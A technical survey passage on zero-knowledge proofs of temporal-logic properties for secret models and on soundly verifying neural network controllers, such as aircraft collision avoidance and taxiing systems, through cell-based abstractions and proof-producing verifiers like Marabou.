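By Farkas' lemma, a contradiction of this kind exists whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. We can multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers, called a Farkas witness, and add them so that the variables cancel, leaving 0 ≤ some negative number. In the example, both multipliers are 1. If the rank were 3x, the public inequality would be 3x − 3x′ ≤ 0, and the multipliers would be 3 for the secret inequality and 1 for the public one.

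The lemma reduces a claim about infinitely many pairs of distances to a calculation with a few numbers. The developer commits to the coefficients and the multipliers and proves in zero knowledge that the calculation is correct. A separate range proof must show that the multipliers are not negative, because the protocol calculates modulo a prime p, where −1 and p − 1 are the same number.

The lemma applies to fractions, but the model's variables are whole numbers. If a rule could break the ranks only at a distance of 2.5, the vehicle would be safe because the distance is always a whole number, yet no witness would exist. A developer can therefore fail to prove a true property, and an auditor should not treat a missing proof as evidence of a fault.

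### Folding thousands of obligations into one

Each combination of a rule, an automaton transition and a pair of pieces of the ranking function produces one obligation. To avoid thousands of separate matrix proofs, the developer multiplies each obligation by a different power of a random number r, adds the results and proves the total. If any obligation is false, the total is also false for almost every r.

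Each obligation contains a product of two secrets, the coefficients and the multipliers, so the developer has to add up the coefficients and the multipliers separately. Multiplying the two sums also produces cross terms that mix different obligations, and the developer commits to these cross terms before learning r. Suppose three obligations get the exponents 0, 1 and 2. The middle obligation is then multiplied by r¹⁺¹ = r², and the cross term of the other two by r⁰⁺² = r². A dishonest developer could hide an error in the middle obligation by putting the opposite error into that cross term. The exponents 0, 1 and 3 prevent this, because the obligations are multiplied by r⁰, r² and r⁶ and the cross terms by r, r³ and r⁴. In general, no exponent may lie exactly halfway between two others.

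The symbolic proof is not of constant size, because the range proofs stay outside the folding and the number of cross terms grows faster than the number of obligations. Berrang and colleagues note that general-purpose proof systems could make its size constant, but the prover would have to do more work.

### Small proofs, large computations

Berrang and colleagues tested both schemes with a two-hour limit on a machine with 32 virtual processors and 64 GB of memory. The explicit scheme handled models of up to about 2¹² states and the symbolic one up to about 2²¹. Among the benchmarks, they proved that no process waits forever in a round-robin scheduler and that a client requesting a network address over DHCP eventually either succeeds or gives up. In the table, "preparation" means listing the forbidden transitions or computing the Farkas witnesses.

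| Model | States | Scheme | Preparation | Prover | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler, 4 processes | about 300 | explicit | 1 min | 0.7 s | 0.3 s |
| Scheduler, 4 processes | about 300 | symbolic, 13,746 obligations | 3 min | 68 min | 8 min |
| DHCP, short waits | about 3,600 | explicit | 31 min | 1 min | 38 s |
| DHCP, short waits | about 3,600 | symbolic, 2,847 obligations | 43 s | 25 min | 3 min |
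| DHCP, long waits | about 2 million | symbolic, 2,847 obligations | 43 s | 25 min | 3 min |

Longer waits change the constants in the DHCP rules but not the number of rules, so the symbolic scheme takes the same time for 2 million states as for 3,600. The scheduler has few states and many rules, which favours the explicit scheme. With five processes, the scheduler produced 38,427 obligations, and the symbolic prover ran out of memory.

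In the explicit scheme, the constant-size proof saves storage and transmission but does not remove the main bottleneck, which is computation. An ordinary rank checker looks only at the transitions that exist. The auditor here does not know which ones exist, so both parties have to consider every possible transition. The number of possible transitions grows with the square of the number of states, as does the size of the prover's polynomial. The DHCP model with 3,600 states has about 4 million forbidden pairs. In another benchmark, doubling the number of states raised the time for listing the pairs from 14 to 57 seconds and the verifier's time from 0.16 to 0.59 seconds. Berrang and colleagues used a Python program to list the pairs, and a version 100 times faster would probably let that step handle only about ten times as many states.

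The public ranking function also grows. For the six-variable controller model with 10¹² cells, the auditor would receive two group elements and a table of 10¹² ranks, and would have to consider up to 10²⁴ pairs.

### What the ranks give away

The proof and the commitment reveal nothing about the model, but the specification and the ranks can reveal something about it. In the six-state model, the public ranks rule out every transition from d1 except the one to dock. Since every state has a successor, the auditor knows what the vehicle does at d1. A different choice of ranks would not hide this, because the vehicle can pass through d4, d3, d2 and d1 in turn before it docks, so any valid ranks must decrease in that order.

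*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* includes the example of a program that tries to open a network connection and waits longer after each failed attempt. The program's ranking function shows that it gives up after three attempts, and the drop in rank between attempts limits how long the waits can be. For a neural controller, the ranks would resemble a contour map of the state space, on which the vehicle always moves downhill. Someone who knows the plant's dynamics could use them to rule out certain actions by the network in each region.

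A developer may be able to choose ranks that fit the model less closely and so reveal less. Berrang and colleagues leave this choice to the user and say that limiting the leakage systematically is an open problem. Keeping the ranks secret as well would require a different explicit scheme, because in the current one the auditor needs the ranks to list the forbidden transitions.

### A commitment to which model?

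The commitment prevents a developer from swapping models after publishing the string. But the developer chooses the model, and the proof doesn't show that it describes a real controller. The explicit scheme would even accept a commitment to a graph with no transitions. Its polynomial is 0 everywhere, including at the forbidden pairs, and a system with no transitions violates no LTL formula. An auditor could demand a further proof that every state has a successor, but a developer could still commit to the graph of a better vehicle than the real one.

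Hardware buyers face a similar problem when a vendor will not show them a chip design before the sale. Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, point out that if a protocol only hides the formula that describes the design, a dishonest vendor can prove properties of a forged formula. Their protocol ties the secret circuit to a public specification and proves that both compute the same function, though it reveals the approximate number of gates. At the end of the sale, the vendor opens the commitment so the buyer can confirm that the delivered design is the one in the proof.

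*ZSafe* (Liu, Parker and Luo, 2026) also binds the formula to the secret design, and it proves safety properties. It proved 90% of 69 benchmarks within an hour each. The benchmarks were adapted from the 2024 hardware competition and had up to 300,000 gates. The same system could probably prove AG not crash for a closed-loop model written as a circuit, but not AF docked.

An audited developer may never want to open the commitment, except perhaps to investigators after an accident. Committing to the network's weights instead of the model would tie the proof more closely to what the vehicle runs. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs about the training of language models, a developer who has committed to the weights cannot substitute others, change the declared architecture or claim a false score on a public test set. The vehicle could still load a different file. *Zero-Knowledge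 Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a service that attaches to each output a proof that the committed model produced it. A controller that acts many times a second would probably have to log its inputs and actions so that the proofs could be generated later.

### Neural controllers and committed networks

The method handles LTL properties such as "never crash" and "eventually dock", but not the CTL property AG EF restart. For CTL, Berrang and colleagues cite earlier work that uses multi-party computation, in which the parties compute a result together without showing each other their data.

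The explicit scheme requires no particular model structure, so it could be applied to a graph of cells derived from a neural network. But 3,600 states form only a 60 by 60 grid, which is enough for about two variables, such as distance and speed.

The symbolic scheme might be a better match for small networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with 0. For a fixed pattern of active units, the whole network is a linear function, so each pattern could become one guarded command if the plant is also linear. Nobody appears to have tried this, and larger networks would probably have too many patterns. A single layer of 50 units with two inputs divides the input plane into at most 1,276 pieces, which might be manageable, but 128 units in two layers have 2¹²⁸ conceivable patterns. Far fewer will occur in practice, though the number can still grow exponentially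 with the size of the network.

*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), an early system for proofs about secret networks, ran into the same growth. It proves in zero knowledge that a network treats individuals fairly, but its method goes through the possible activation patterns. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) puts *FairProof*'s limit at about 100 parameters. Later systems avoid this enumeration. *FairZK* (2025) derives a bound on unfairness from the weights and aggregate information about the inputs, and took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 47 million parameters.

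Zhong and colleagues prove robustness, meaning that no input within a given distance of a chosen one changes the network's answer. Their system, PANDA, keeps the network's weights secret but reveals its architecture. It encloses each unit's output between two straight lines and carries these bounds through the network. The prover searches for good lines outside the cryptographic protocol, so the proof only has to confirm that they are valid. For a network with 2.9 million parameters, proving took about four minutes on one processor core with ReLU units and five and a half with smoother ones, and verification took 10 to 14 seconds. They timed versions of the protocols without the zero-knowledge layer, which they expect to add only a small constant factor.

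In *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026), the model's owner and the input's owner instead compute the bounds jointly, which takes 0.1 to 200 seconds. This also hides the input, but it assumes that both parties follow the protocol, which is a strong assumption about a developer under audit.

Proofs about selected inputs leave room for manipulation. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) engineered training data so that a model could be proved over 99% accurate on the audit's data set while scoring below 30% on fresh samples from the same distribution. A model checker's verdict covers every state of the model it checks, so this attack does not work against it.

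PANDA could in principle provide the missing connection between a committed network and a committed graph, since it can prove bounds on a network's output over a whole box of inputs, and a modeller needs such bounds for every cell. One of its test networks chooses actions for a lunar lander and has two hidden layers of 64 units. Each proof for this network took 37 seconds to produce and 1.5 seconds to check, and occupied 5 MB. At that rate, a grid of 3,600 cells would take about 37 hours to prove on one core and an hour and a half to check, and the proofs would occupy 18 GB. The bounds would have to remain secret too, because publishing them for all 3,600 cells would reveal the controller's behaviour almost completely. The prover would then also have to show that the graph's transitions follow from the hidden bounds and the plant's dynamics, and nobody seems to have built a proof of this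 kind.

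## Aircraft controllers divided into cells: when a verdict carries over to the network

A certificate applies to a finite-state model, so an auditor also needs to know how the network was converted into that model and what information was lost. Most of the detailed worked examples concern aircraft. ACAS X is a family of collision avoidance systems that give advice when another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close. Its logic is a numeric table too large for the memory of certified avionics, and researchers have proposed replacing it with neural networks about a thousandth of the size. The networks only approximate the table, so nobody can use it to look up what they will advise in every encounter.

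### From a network to a graph of cells

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built two open-source systems inspired by early versions of ACAS X. VerticalCAS advises the pilot to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. Both aim to avoid a near midair collision, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and, for VerticalCAS, within 100 feet vertically.

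VerticalCAS has nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network takes as inputs the altitude difference, the aircraft's own climb rate and the number of seconds until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. Julian and Kochenderfer cut these three variables into 380, 43 and 40 intervals, which gives 653,600 cells. The cells are narrower where the aircraft are at similar altitudes, because precision matters most there.

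For each cell, a network verification tool called ReluVal then determined which of the nine advisories the network could give at one or more points in the cell. This took 52.5 million queries and about five and a half hours of processor time. The model treats each of those advisories as possible from every point in the cell.

The next step is to bound the aircraft's motion. In one cell, for example, the intruder is 200 to 210 feet below and the aircraft is climbing at 10 to 12 feet per second. If the network might advise a climb there, and the pilot responds by accelerating upwards at 12.2 feet per second squared, the intruder will be between 216.1 and 228.1 feet below one second later, and the climb rate will be between 22.2 and 24.2 feet per second. The model therefore has a transition from the first cell to every cell that overlaps this region.

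Julian and Kochenderfer started from all the cells 40 seconds before the loss of horizontal separation and followed the transitions second by second. When the countdown reached zero, no reachable cell contained a near collision, and 29 seconds later the set of reachable cells stopped changing. The set of all visited cells is an invariant, so a list of them could serve as a certificate for AG not crash.

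Julian and Kochenderfer had already used the method to prove a liveness property. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) applies it to the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. The set of reachable cells shrank until only the goal was left, which proves that the car eventually reaches the goal from every starting position (AF goal).

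A controller that works from camera images needs an extra step. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft using a wing camera. They replaced the camera with a second network that generates a runway image from the aircraft's position and heading, and divided each of those variables into 128 intervals.

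| System | Cells | Time to bound the network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 341,523 | 73 seconds | always reaches the goal |
| VerticalCAS | 653,600 | 5.5 CPU-hours | no near collision |
| HorizontalCAS | 74.1 million | 227 CPU-hours | no near collision at one fixed pair of speeds |
| Taxiing aircraft | 16,384 | not reported | stays on the runway if the initial heading error is small |

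### Which verdicts survive

All these results are claims about every run, and a model that over-approximates the closed loop is enough to support them because it simulates the loop. This means that every starting point of the loop lies in an initial cell and that, whenever the loop can step from a point x to a point y, the model has a transition from x's cell to y's cell. Every run of the loop therefore follows a path in the model. If no path in the model reaches a crash, no run of the loop does either, and if every path reaches dock, so does every run.

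Each cell's labels must also match the points inside it. The easiest way to ensure this is to draw the cell boundaries so that each label is true throughout a cell or nowhere in it. If a label is true in only part of a cell, a modeller who wants to prove AG not crash and AF dock has to label the cell crash if any of its points is a crash, and dock only if all its points are docked.

The argument doesn't work in the other direction, so EF restart can be true in the model and false of the vehicle. But if EF restart is false in the model, it is also false of the vehicle, because its negation is a universal claim that no path ever reaches restart.

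| Formula | If true in the over-approximation | If false in the over-approximation |
|---|---|---|
| AG not crash, AF dock | true of the loop | undecided |
| EF restart, EG not dock | undecided | false of the loop |
| AG EF restart | undecided | undecided |

Neither verdict on AG EF restart necessarily carries over to the network, because the property combines a claim about all paths with a claim that some path exists. A "yes" depends on paths back to restart and a "no" depends on a path to a stranded state, and these paths may not exist in the network.

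### Two extra transitions at the docking station

Both failures can happen in the six-state docking model, and each needs only one extra transition.

Suppose d2 is a cell covering distances from one to two metres, and the vehicle slows down there to 0.4 metres per step. A vehicle at 1.9 metres moves to 1.5 metres, which is still in d2, so the over-approximation needs a transition from d2 to itself. The model now has a path that goes from d4 to d2 and stays there forever. AF dock is therefore false in the model and no ranks can pass the check, even though the real vehicle leaves d2 after at most three steps and always docks.

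Splitting d2 into three cells, each a third of a metre wide, removes the loop, because the vehicle then moves farther in one step than a cell is wide. Julian and Kochenderfer did the same for the mountain car, splitting any cell that could reach itself. They needed the smallest cells where the car is slow, at the bottom of the valley, and on a stretch of hillside where the engine barely overcomes gravity. With larger cells there, the model would show the car stuck on the slope.

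When Julian and Kochenderfer added disturbances to the engine's force, they could prove that the car reaches the goal for disturbances up to 0.25. In simulations that applied the worst disturbance at each step, the car reached it for all disturbances below 0.5. At least part of this remaining imprecision comes from behaviour that exists only in the model.

The second failure is worse for an auditor because it produces a certificate. Suppose the operator can no longer send a docked vehicle back, so it now stays docked permanently. If one of the network's outputs became positive, the docking clamp would release and the vehicle would back off to d4. That output stays below −1 over the dock cell, but the modeller's tool can only show that it stays below 0.2, so the modeller has to add a transition from dock to d4.

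This gives exactly the original six-state model, so the original certificate for AG EF d4 passes every test. The certificate is valid and the verdict is true of the model, but no real vehicle returns to d4 after docking. The model is a correct over-approximation, but it was a mistake to use it for an existential claim.

### Bisimulation

A stronger relation, bisimulation, preserves every CTL formula. It adds the converse condition that if the model has a transition from cell c to cell d, every point of c can step to some point of d. The loop can then follow any path of the model, and vice versa, so a point satisfies a "some path" or "all paths" formula exactly when its cell does. For nested formulas such as AG EF d4, the same argument applies first to the inner part and then to the outer.

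Bisimulation is very hard to achieve with a grid. If there are no disturbances and no operator, each point has a single successor, so all the points in a cell would have to move to the same next cell. In the docking model, d4 breaks this rule because slow vehicles move to d3 and fast ones to d2. Bisimulation is realistic mainly when the plant is a program with a few discrete variables, because the modeller can then give each program state its own state in the model.

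A similar issue comes up when engineers use a finite model to design a controller. *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2023) notes that a winning strategy in the model yields a correct controller only if the model is suitably related to the original system. It names two such relations, alternating bisimulation and feedback refinement, which take account of who makes each choice.

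### May and must transitions

Another way to handle existential claims is to record two kinds of transition. A "may" transition from c to d means that some point of c might step into d, as in an ordinary over-approximation. A "must" transition means that every point of c can step into d. Universal operators range over the may transitions, and existential operators use only the must transitions. If a must path leads from c to restart, a run from any point of c can follow it, because each step is available wherever in the cell the previous one ended. A "yes" therefore carries over to the network for universal claims, existential claims, and mixtures such as AG EF d4. Some questions get no answer because a may path exists but no must path does.

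The certificate hardly changes. For AG EF d4, the checker tests the invariant on the may transitions and requires each chosen successor to be a must transition. It would reject the certificate for the vehicle with the docking clamp, because the transition from dock to d4 comes from loose bounds and is only a may transition. If the operator can send the vehicle back from any docked position, that transition is a must transition and the checker accepts it.

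In this simple form, however, must transitions are too strict for the rest of the docking model. Slow vehicles in d3 go to d2 and fast ones go to d1, so no single successor is available from all of d3. This can be fixed by letting a must transition lead to a set of cells, here d2 and d1 together, and requiring every cell in the set to have a lower rank. Since d2 has rank 3, the rank of d3 then has to rise from 3 to 4. A single certificate now shows that the operator can always get the vehicle back, which previously took two.

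A modeller can often get such transitions from existing bounds. If the region reachable from a cell in one step lies entirely inside the union of d1 and d2, every vehicle in the cell ends up in one of the two.

If the loop is deterministic, each state has only one future, so "some path" means the same as "all paths". The auditor can then ask for AF restart instead of EF restart, and an ordinary over-approximation is enough to prove it.

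### Sampling the network at the centre of a cell

So far the model has had too many transitions. A missing transition is more dangerous, because even AG not crash can then hold in the model but fail for the vehicle. The certificate checker cannot detect the missing transition, just as it could not detect the forgotten headwind in the docking example.

Such gaps arise when the modeller runs the network only at the centre of each cell and assumes that it takes the same action everywhere in the cell. For example, suppose a controller brakes when 0.9 − x is at least 0, and a cell covers x from 0 to 1. At the centre the value is 0.4, so the controller brakes and the cell looks safe, but the controller does not brake when x is above 0.9. Bounding the expression over the whole cell gives values from −0.1 to 0.9, which shows that both actions are possible and that the model needs transitions for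 both.

More samples help, but they give no guarantee. In this example the gap takes up a tenth of the cell, so at least one of a hundred random points would almost certainly land in it. If the gap took up a thousandth of the cell, all hundred points would miss it about 90% of the time. Julian and Kochenderfer tried a hundred random points per cell on the mountain car and found 344,126 combinations of a cell and an action. ReluVal found 344,127, in less than half the time. A verdict about every run can depend on a single transition, so even one missing action in 341,523 cells can make it wrong.

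The alternative is to change the controller so that the shortcut becomes correct. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) rounds the aircraft's state to the centre of its cell before passing it to the network. ACAS Xu is the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, and its proposed neural replacement uses 45 networks. The rounded controller behaves like a lookup table, so running a network once per cell gives its exact behaviour, however large the network is. The proof must still cover the aircraft's motion from every point of the cell. With the aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes, under idealised assumptions such as perfect sensors.

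They stress that this does not prove the original system safe. An auditor therefore has to check that the deployed controller includes the rounding step. Over the full range of speeds, their search for collisions in the rounded system also found starting positions from which aircraft controlled by the original networks collided, usually within a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network turned it back. Random simulation rarely finds such cases. For aircraft approaching each other vertically as well as horizontally, a batch of 1.5 million simulations contained 0.07 collisions on average.

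Other methods build the rounding into the controller from the start. *NNSynth* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) evaluates a trained network only at cell centres and uses the outputs to guide a search that produces a controller with one fixed action per cell. The guarantee applies to that controller, not to the network. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) also uses controllers that take one action per cell, which avoids most of the difficulty of bounding a network over a continuous region. It cites findings that coarse rounding of a controller's inputs often reduces performance only slightly on standard control tasks.

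### Motion between time steps

The cell models of VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS describe the aircraft only once a second. Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, object that this isn't fully sound, because a collision could happen between two of those instants. In their ACAS Xu study, the aircraft fly at 700 and 600 feet per second, so the distance between them shrinks by 1,300 feet each second when they approach head-on. The collision circle is only 1,000 feet across, so the intruder could cross it between two checks.

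The objection matters less for HorizontalCAS. Its two aircraft fly at 200 and 185 feet per second, so they approach each other at no more than 385 feet per second. The proof gives a separation of 1,046 feet at the instants it checks, so the distance cannot fall below about 850 feet between two such instants. An auditor can make this calculation only if the proof reports a margin and not just "safe".

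Clavière and colleagues closed the gap by enclosing the whole motion during each second in ten successive boxes. They also accounted for the controller's computing time, so each command takes effect one period after the measurement it depends on. They divided the possible first sightings of the intruder into 198,764 boxes and followed each for up to 20 seconds. After about 12 days on 24 processor cores, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the initial states. Intruders approaching from the left or right were the hardest cases.

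Shortening the time step alone doesn't solve the problem. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) varied how often the taxiing controller acts while keeping the same 16,384 cells.

| Control rate | Share of cells proved to stay on the runway |
|---|---|
| 1 per second | 90% |
| 2 per second | 89% |
| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
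| continuous | 84% |

The proof fails when the controller runs faster, even though faster control normally makes a vehicle steer better. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues attribute this to the over-approximation error, which accumulates at every step. The loop at d2 suggests how this error makes the proof fail. At 100 decisions a second, the aircraft rolls five centimetres per step, while a cell is about 17 centimetres wide. Many cells then have transitions both to themselves and to their neighbours, so the model probably contains paths on which the heading never improves and the position drifts outwards cell by cell.

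For continuous control, they replaced the network in each cell with a linear function plus an error margin. The 84% in the table depends on those margins, and verification tools could neither confirm nor refute them for about 80% of the cells. For a few cells, the tools showed that the margin was slightly too small. Widening all the margins by 10% lowered the result only to 83%, but most of the margins remain unproved. The verification queries have since become a benchmark for such tools, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

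Even the motion over a single step may be approximate. *Closing the Loop* (2026) presents a closed-loop verifier whose step-by-step systems come from Euler integration, which assumes constant speed during each step. For a car braking at two metres per second squared, a one-second Euler step gives a distance that is one metre too long, and a 0.1-second step gives one that is one centimetre too long. No certificate for the resulting model can reveal this error, but the modeller can bound it and enlarge every reachable region accordingly.

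### States outside the grid

The closed loop can leave the region the grid covers or enter it from outside. The VerticalCAS cells cover intruders up to 3,000 feet above or below, but an intruder could climb into that range with only ten seconds left on the countdown. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore add the cells at the top and bottom edges to the reachable set at every step, as if a new intruder could appear there at any time.

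Transitions that leave the grid need similar care. If the modeller's program drops them without warning, a cell near the edge loses some of its successors and looks safer than it is. A checker would detect this only if a cell lost all its successors, since every state must have at least one. A better model adds a state called "outside", with transitions back to every cell where the loop could re-enter the grid. The gap is then visible in the certificate, because an invariant that includes "outside" proves safety only if the modeller can justify treating that state as safe.

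The quantities a proof holds fixed also limit what it covers. The HorizontalCAS proof covers one pair of speeds, so it does not apply to an intruder flying at 250 feet per second. Initial proof attempts with two equally fast aircraft failed because the over-approximation let the intruder get closer than it really could.

### Controllers with memory

A cell specifies where the plant is, but some controllers' actions also depend on their earlier actions. VerticalCAS uses the previous advisory to choose among its nine networks, so the model's state must include that advisory. Otherwise, the same position can lead to different actions, and the model may contain only one of them, which a certificate would not reveal.

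To allow for human pilots responding up to three seconds late, Julian and Kochenderfer also kept track of the last three advisories, any of which the pilot might still be following. With nine advisories, there are up to 729 such sequences for each cell. This larger model contained near collisions that the simpler one had excluded. The pilot could start to climb on an old advisory just as the network switched to "descend", then descend just as it switched back, and so on until the aircraft nearly collided. A rule against reversing the advisory more than once restored the proof.

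A recurrent network, which carries a vector of real numbers from one step to the next, is much harder to model. Cutting each of 64 such numbers into two intervals would multiply the number of states by 2⁶⁴. One option is to extract a small finite-state controller from the network, an approach that *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) mentions among related work. As with rounding, a guarantee for the extracted controller applies to the original network only if the two provably behave alike. Otherwise the developer has to deploy the extracted controller.

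### Runway images from a generator

The taxiing aircraft's controller reads a greyscale image of 8 by 16 pixels, and nobody can write down a formula for all the pixel patterns that show a runway. Katz and colleagues use a generator network that produces an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two latent variables, which stand for everything else that affects the image, such as which part of a centreline dash is visible. The standard cell method can then be applied to the generator and controller joined as a single network. The analysis shows that if the aircraft starts on the runway with a heading error below ten degrees, it gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

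This guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. The generator was trained on 10,000 flight-simulator images from one 200-metre stretch of one runway, which probably do not include wet tarmac, a different time of day or a dirty lens. After the first verification results, Katz and colleagues also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, because images near the edge of the range had odd artefacts. This was reasonable, since a real camera would not produce those artefacts, but a modeller could remove inconvenient behaviour in the same way and the certificate would not show it.

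For each training image, they found the closest image the generator can produce and used the distance between the two to measure how much the generator misses. This is useful for comparing generators, but it doesn't cover images that nobody collected. A small distance is not a proof either, because the controller may react differently to two very similar images.

In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) give the latent variables a physical meaning, such as lighting, so an auditor can see which conditions a proof covers. The latent variables in the older generator had no direct interpretation. The new image model also reproduces unseen simulator images more faithfully than earlier generators with up to 130 times as many parameters.

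Akinwande and colleagues also improved the verification method and tested it on a car that brakes in an emergency. With an existing greyscale image generator, the previous best verifier had left 38% of the starting states undecided, and the new procedure decided all of them. With colour images and their own image model, it decided over 80%. These figures count states where the procedure found a failure as decided. They acknowledge that a guarantee holds for the real system only as far as the image model is faithful.

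### When the plant model is wrong

The aircraft proofs also depend on assumptions about pilots and intruders. For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer widened the range of accelerations with which the pilot might respond. The proof held when they added 5 feet per second squared in either direction but failed when they added 6. They note that the failure could be due to over-approximation, so it doesn't show that the real system is unsafe.

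HorizontalCAS was far less tolerant. For the first set of networks, the proof failed as soon as either aircraft could deviate slightly from its assumed turn rate. A second set, trained to give more alerts, allowed deviations of 0.2 degrees per second. An intruder turning at that rate would take half an hour to fly a full circle. The designers had originally trained the system for intruders turning at up to one degree per second, so the proof covers a much narrower range of turn rates than the training did. Bak and Tran, like Clavière and colleagues, assume that the intruder flies in a straight line.

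Flight recordings can reveal a wrong plant model, which a certificate cannot do. The auditor can check that the model has a transition between the cells before and after each recorded step. A single step without one proves that the model is not an over-approximation, whether the cause is the plant, the camera, the controller's memory or centre sampling. The auditor would need denser recordings to catch motion between steps. Like all testing, the check can miss errors, and it cannot show that a transition in the model is spurious.

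### Smaller cells, larger certificates

The obvious remedy for a coarse model is smaller cells, which tighten the bounds, remove spurious loops and turn more may transitions into must transitions. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a 2026 survey, says that cell-based models are quite flexible in the temporal specifications they can handle, but that a faithful finite model is unrealistic in most cases and that such models explode in size.

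Splitting only the problem cells limits the growth. In the docking model, the spurious loop at d2 added two rows to the certificate. But this works only if a few cells cause the problems. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed for a position error of up to 5% in HorizontalCAS, every cell needed wider input bounds. ReluVal took about a hundred times as long, and the proof still failed.

If the whole grid is too coarse, the number of cells added by refining it depends on the number of variables. Halving the width of every cell doubles the number of intervals for each variable, so a model with two variables gets four times as many cells and one with six gets 64 times as many. The number of transitions can increase even faster because, as Majumdar and colleagues point out, it grows with the square of the number of states. In the six-variable model, if disturbances make the vehicle's next position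 uncertain by a fixed amount, the region of possible positions covers up to 64 times as many of the smaller cells, so the total number of transitions could rise by a factor of about 4,000.

The six-variable controller model has 10¹² cells, so a rank table with one byte per cell takes up one terabyte. Halving the cell width along every variable would enlarge the table to 64 terabytes. At the pace of the verified checker for Markov decision processes, checking it would take about 60 years instead of one.

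## Proofs about the network itself, and the effect of rounding

The certificates described so far do not check whether the model's transitions are correct. In a cell model, a transition is often missing because a neural network verifier such as ReluVal has reported that no input in the cell makes the network choose a certain action. If the verifier finds such an input, anyone can confirm it by running the network, but an auditor has to trust a report that none exists. A wrong report can leave the same kind of gap in the model as sampling at cell centres, and no certificate for the model reveals it.

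### One neuron, two cases

Suppose a controller chooses the action with the highest score, and the modeller wants to prove that it never brakes in a given cell. The verifier looks for an input in the cell at which braking scores at least as high as every other action. The edges of the cell and the comparisons between scores are linear inequalities, and the weighted sums inside the network are linear. Each ReLU unit is nonlinear overall but linear within each of its two phases, active and inactive. The verifier can therefore rule out such an input by splitting the problem into cases, each fixing the phases of some units, and showing that the inequalities contradict each other in every case.

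The smallest example is a single unit, y = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. The claim is that y is at most 1, so a counterexample would have y > 1.

- If the unit is active, y = x. Adding y − x ≤ 0, x ≤ 1 and −y < −1 cancels both variables and leaves 0 < 0, which is false.
- If the unit is inactive, y = 0. Adding y ≤ 0 and −y < −1 leaves 0 < −1, which is also false.

The proof consists of the split and a Farkas witness for each case. The witnesses are the same kind of multipliers as in the zero-knowledge scheme, and here they are all 1.

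Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added proofs of this kind to a verifier called Marabou. To their knowledge, no other verifier could produce proofs at the time. They illustrate the method with two units in a row. The first receives x₁ − x₂, where x₁ is between 2 and 3 and x₂ is between −1 and 1. The second receives −2 times the first unit's output, and its own output is y. The claim is that y never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The proof is a tree with three leaves:

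- The first unit is inactive. Then x₁ − x₂ would have to be at most 0, but it is at least 1.
- The first unit is active and the second inactive. Then y is 0, which is outside the range.
- Both are active. Then the second unit receives −2(x₁ − x₂), which is at most −2, but an active unit needs an input of at least 0.

The checker confirms that the root of the tree matches the query, that every split covers both phases, and that the sum at every leaf is a contradiction. It does not have to choose which unit to split on, and much of the ingenuity in the verifier's design goes into that choice.

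Splitting takes a lot of computation, so verifiers avoid it where they can. In the one-unit example, x ≤ 1 implies ReLU(x) ≤ 1 in either phase, so no split is needed. Marabou records a step like this as a lemma, with the rule it used and the multipliers that prove the premise. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

### How large the proofs are

Isac and colleagues tested the method in 2022 on 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Marabou returned "no such input" for 113 of 180 queries. The proofs for those queries had over 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per query. A balanced tree of that size is about 14 splits deep, so in most branches the bounds must have fixed the phases of nearly all the units without a split.

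The checker rejected 77 of the leaves, probably because of rounding errors in Marabou. The team passed these leaves to cvc5, a slower solver with more reliable arithmetic, which proved each of them in under 20 seconds. The verdicts were therefore right even though the proofs were faulty, as with the wrong rank for d2. Producing proofs added 5.7% to the running time on average. This figure slightly understates the overhead, because the team had to switch off some of Marabou's bound-tightening components that did not yet support proofs. The proofs also do not cover preprocessing, which ran before proof production started. *Marabou 2.0* (2024) still describes proof production as compatible with only some of the verifier's features.

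Memory was a bigger problem than time. Marabou stored every lemma it derived, whether or not the proof needed it. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, found that 57 of the 180 ACAS Xu queries ran out of memory on machines with 16 GB. They work backwards from each leaf and keep only the lemmas that it uses, directly or through other lemmas. This alone eliminated the memory failures and raised the number of completed proofs from 82 to 107, although 29 queries now reached the five-hour time limit.

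They then remove more lemmas where the contradiction at a leaf has slack. Suppose the sum at a leaf comes to 0 ≤ −2, and a lemma that tightened one bound contributed 1 to that slack. With the original, looser bound, the sum is 0 ≤ −1, which is still a contradiction, so the leaf doesn't need the lemma.

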